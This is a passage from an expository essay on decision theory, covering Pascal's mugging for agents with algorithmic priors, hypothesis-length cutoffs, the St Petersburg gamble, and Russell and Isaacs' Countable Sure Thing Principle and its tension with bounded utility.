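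The lambda-calculus records given earlier show how abruptly the total can change. In the table, each bit of output stands for one life.

| Cutoff | Largest known output | Weight × output |
|---|---|---|
| 34 bits | 327,686 lives | About 0.00002 |
| 36 bits | More than 10^77 lives | More than 10^66 |
| 40 bits | About 10↑↑↑16 lives | Practically 10↑↑↑16 |

If the 34-bit program favours one action and the 36-bit program favours another, allowing two more bits reverses the agent's decision.

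The agent can't avoid the problem by choosing a very small N, because its hypotheses also have to reproduce what it has seen. After 10,000 coin tosses, almost certainly no program much shorter than 10,000 bits fits its data, so a cutoff of 1,000 bits would leave it with no hypotheses. It could instead drop every hypothesis more than N bits longer than the shortest one that fits. With N at 300, this excludes a mugger whose powers add 332 bits. But if some other hypothesis can link the agent's choice to an enormous number of lives within those 300 bits, it will dominate the agent's expected-utility calculation even if no stranger mentions it.

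### The cost of leaving utility unbounded

Unbounded utility causes problems even for an agent that never meets a mugger or a devil. *Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) describes Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount and owns a ticket for the St Petersburg gamble. In this gamble, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the ticket pays 2^n dollars if that happens on toss n. Each possible n adds one dollar to the ticket's expected value, so the expected value is infinite, although the prize is always finite.

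A seller in Long Beach offers Lin a ticket to a separate game with the same rules, plus 100 dollars, in exchange for hers. She gladly spends 50 dollars on the trip. When she arrives, she learns that his ticket has won 16 dollars. Her own ticket, whose result she doesn't know yet, is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she goes home without trading. She would have done so whatever his ticket had won, so she could have predicted before leaving that she would spend 50 dollars and come home with the same ticket.

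For an agent with an algorithmic prior and a computable, unbounded utility function that is never negative, every untried action is like such a ticket. Its expected utility is infinite, but every result the agent can learn about has finite utility. Whatever the agent learns about one action, an untried alternative looks better, so the agent, like Lin, may pay to avoid information or reject the advice of someone who knows more.

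Russell and Isaacs trace the problem to what they call the Countable Sure Thing Principle. Suppose a question has a list of answers, possibly infinite, and an agent would find option Y at least as good as option X whichever answer it learned. The principle says the agent should also find Y at least as good before it learns the answer. Standard decision theory already requires this for finite lists. They argue that the main reasons for the finite version, such as that it is foolish to pay to avoid information, support the infinite version just as well.

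An agent with bounded utility satisfies the principle, but Russell and Isaacs hesitate to require that utility be bounded. They quote the philosopher Vann McGee's objection that with bounded utility, we would give up a thousand years of utter happiness for a Snickers bar today if the happiness started far enough in the future. They agree that this preference is weird and say they aren't sure what to think.

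They also show that the principle allows some goods to be infinitely better than others. Their example is Maggie, for whom a trip to the aquarium is infinitely better than a trip to the park. She first compares how likely each option is to get her to the aquarium, and considers the park only if those probabilities are exactly equal. Her preferences are coherent and cause none of Lin's problems.

With an algorithmic prior, though, Maggie would be easier to rob than anyone else. Two actions will hardly ever give the aquarium exactly the same probability, so she would always be pursuing these differences and never act for the sake of the park. If money matters to her only as much as the park does, a mugger could get five dollars from her by making the aquarium more likely by one part in 10^100, without having to name a large number.
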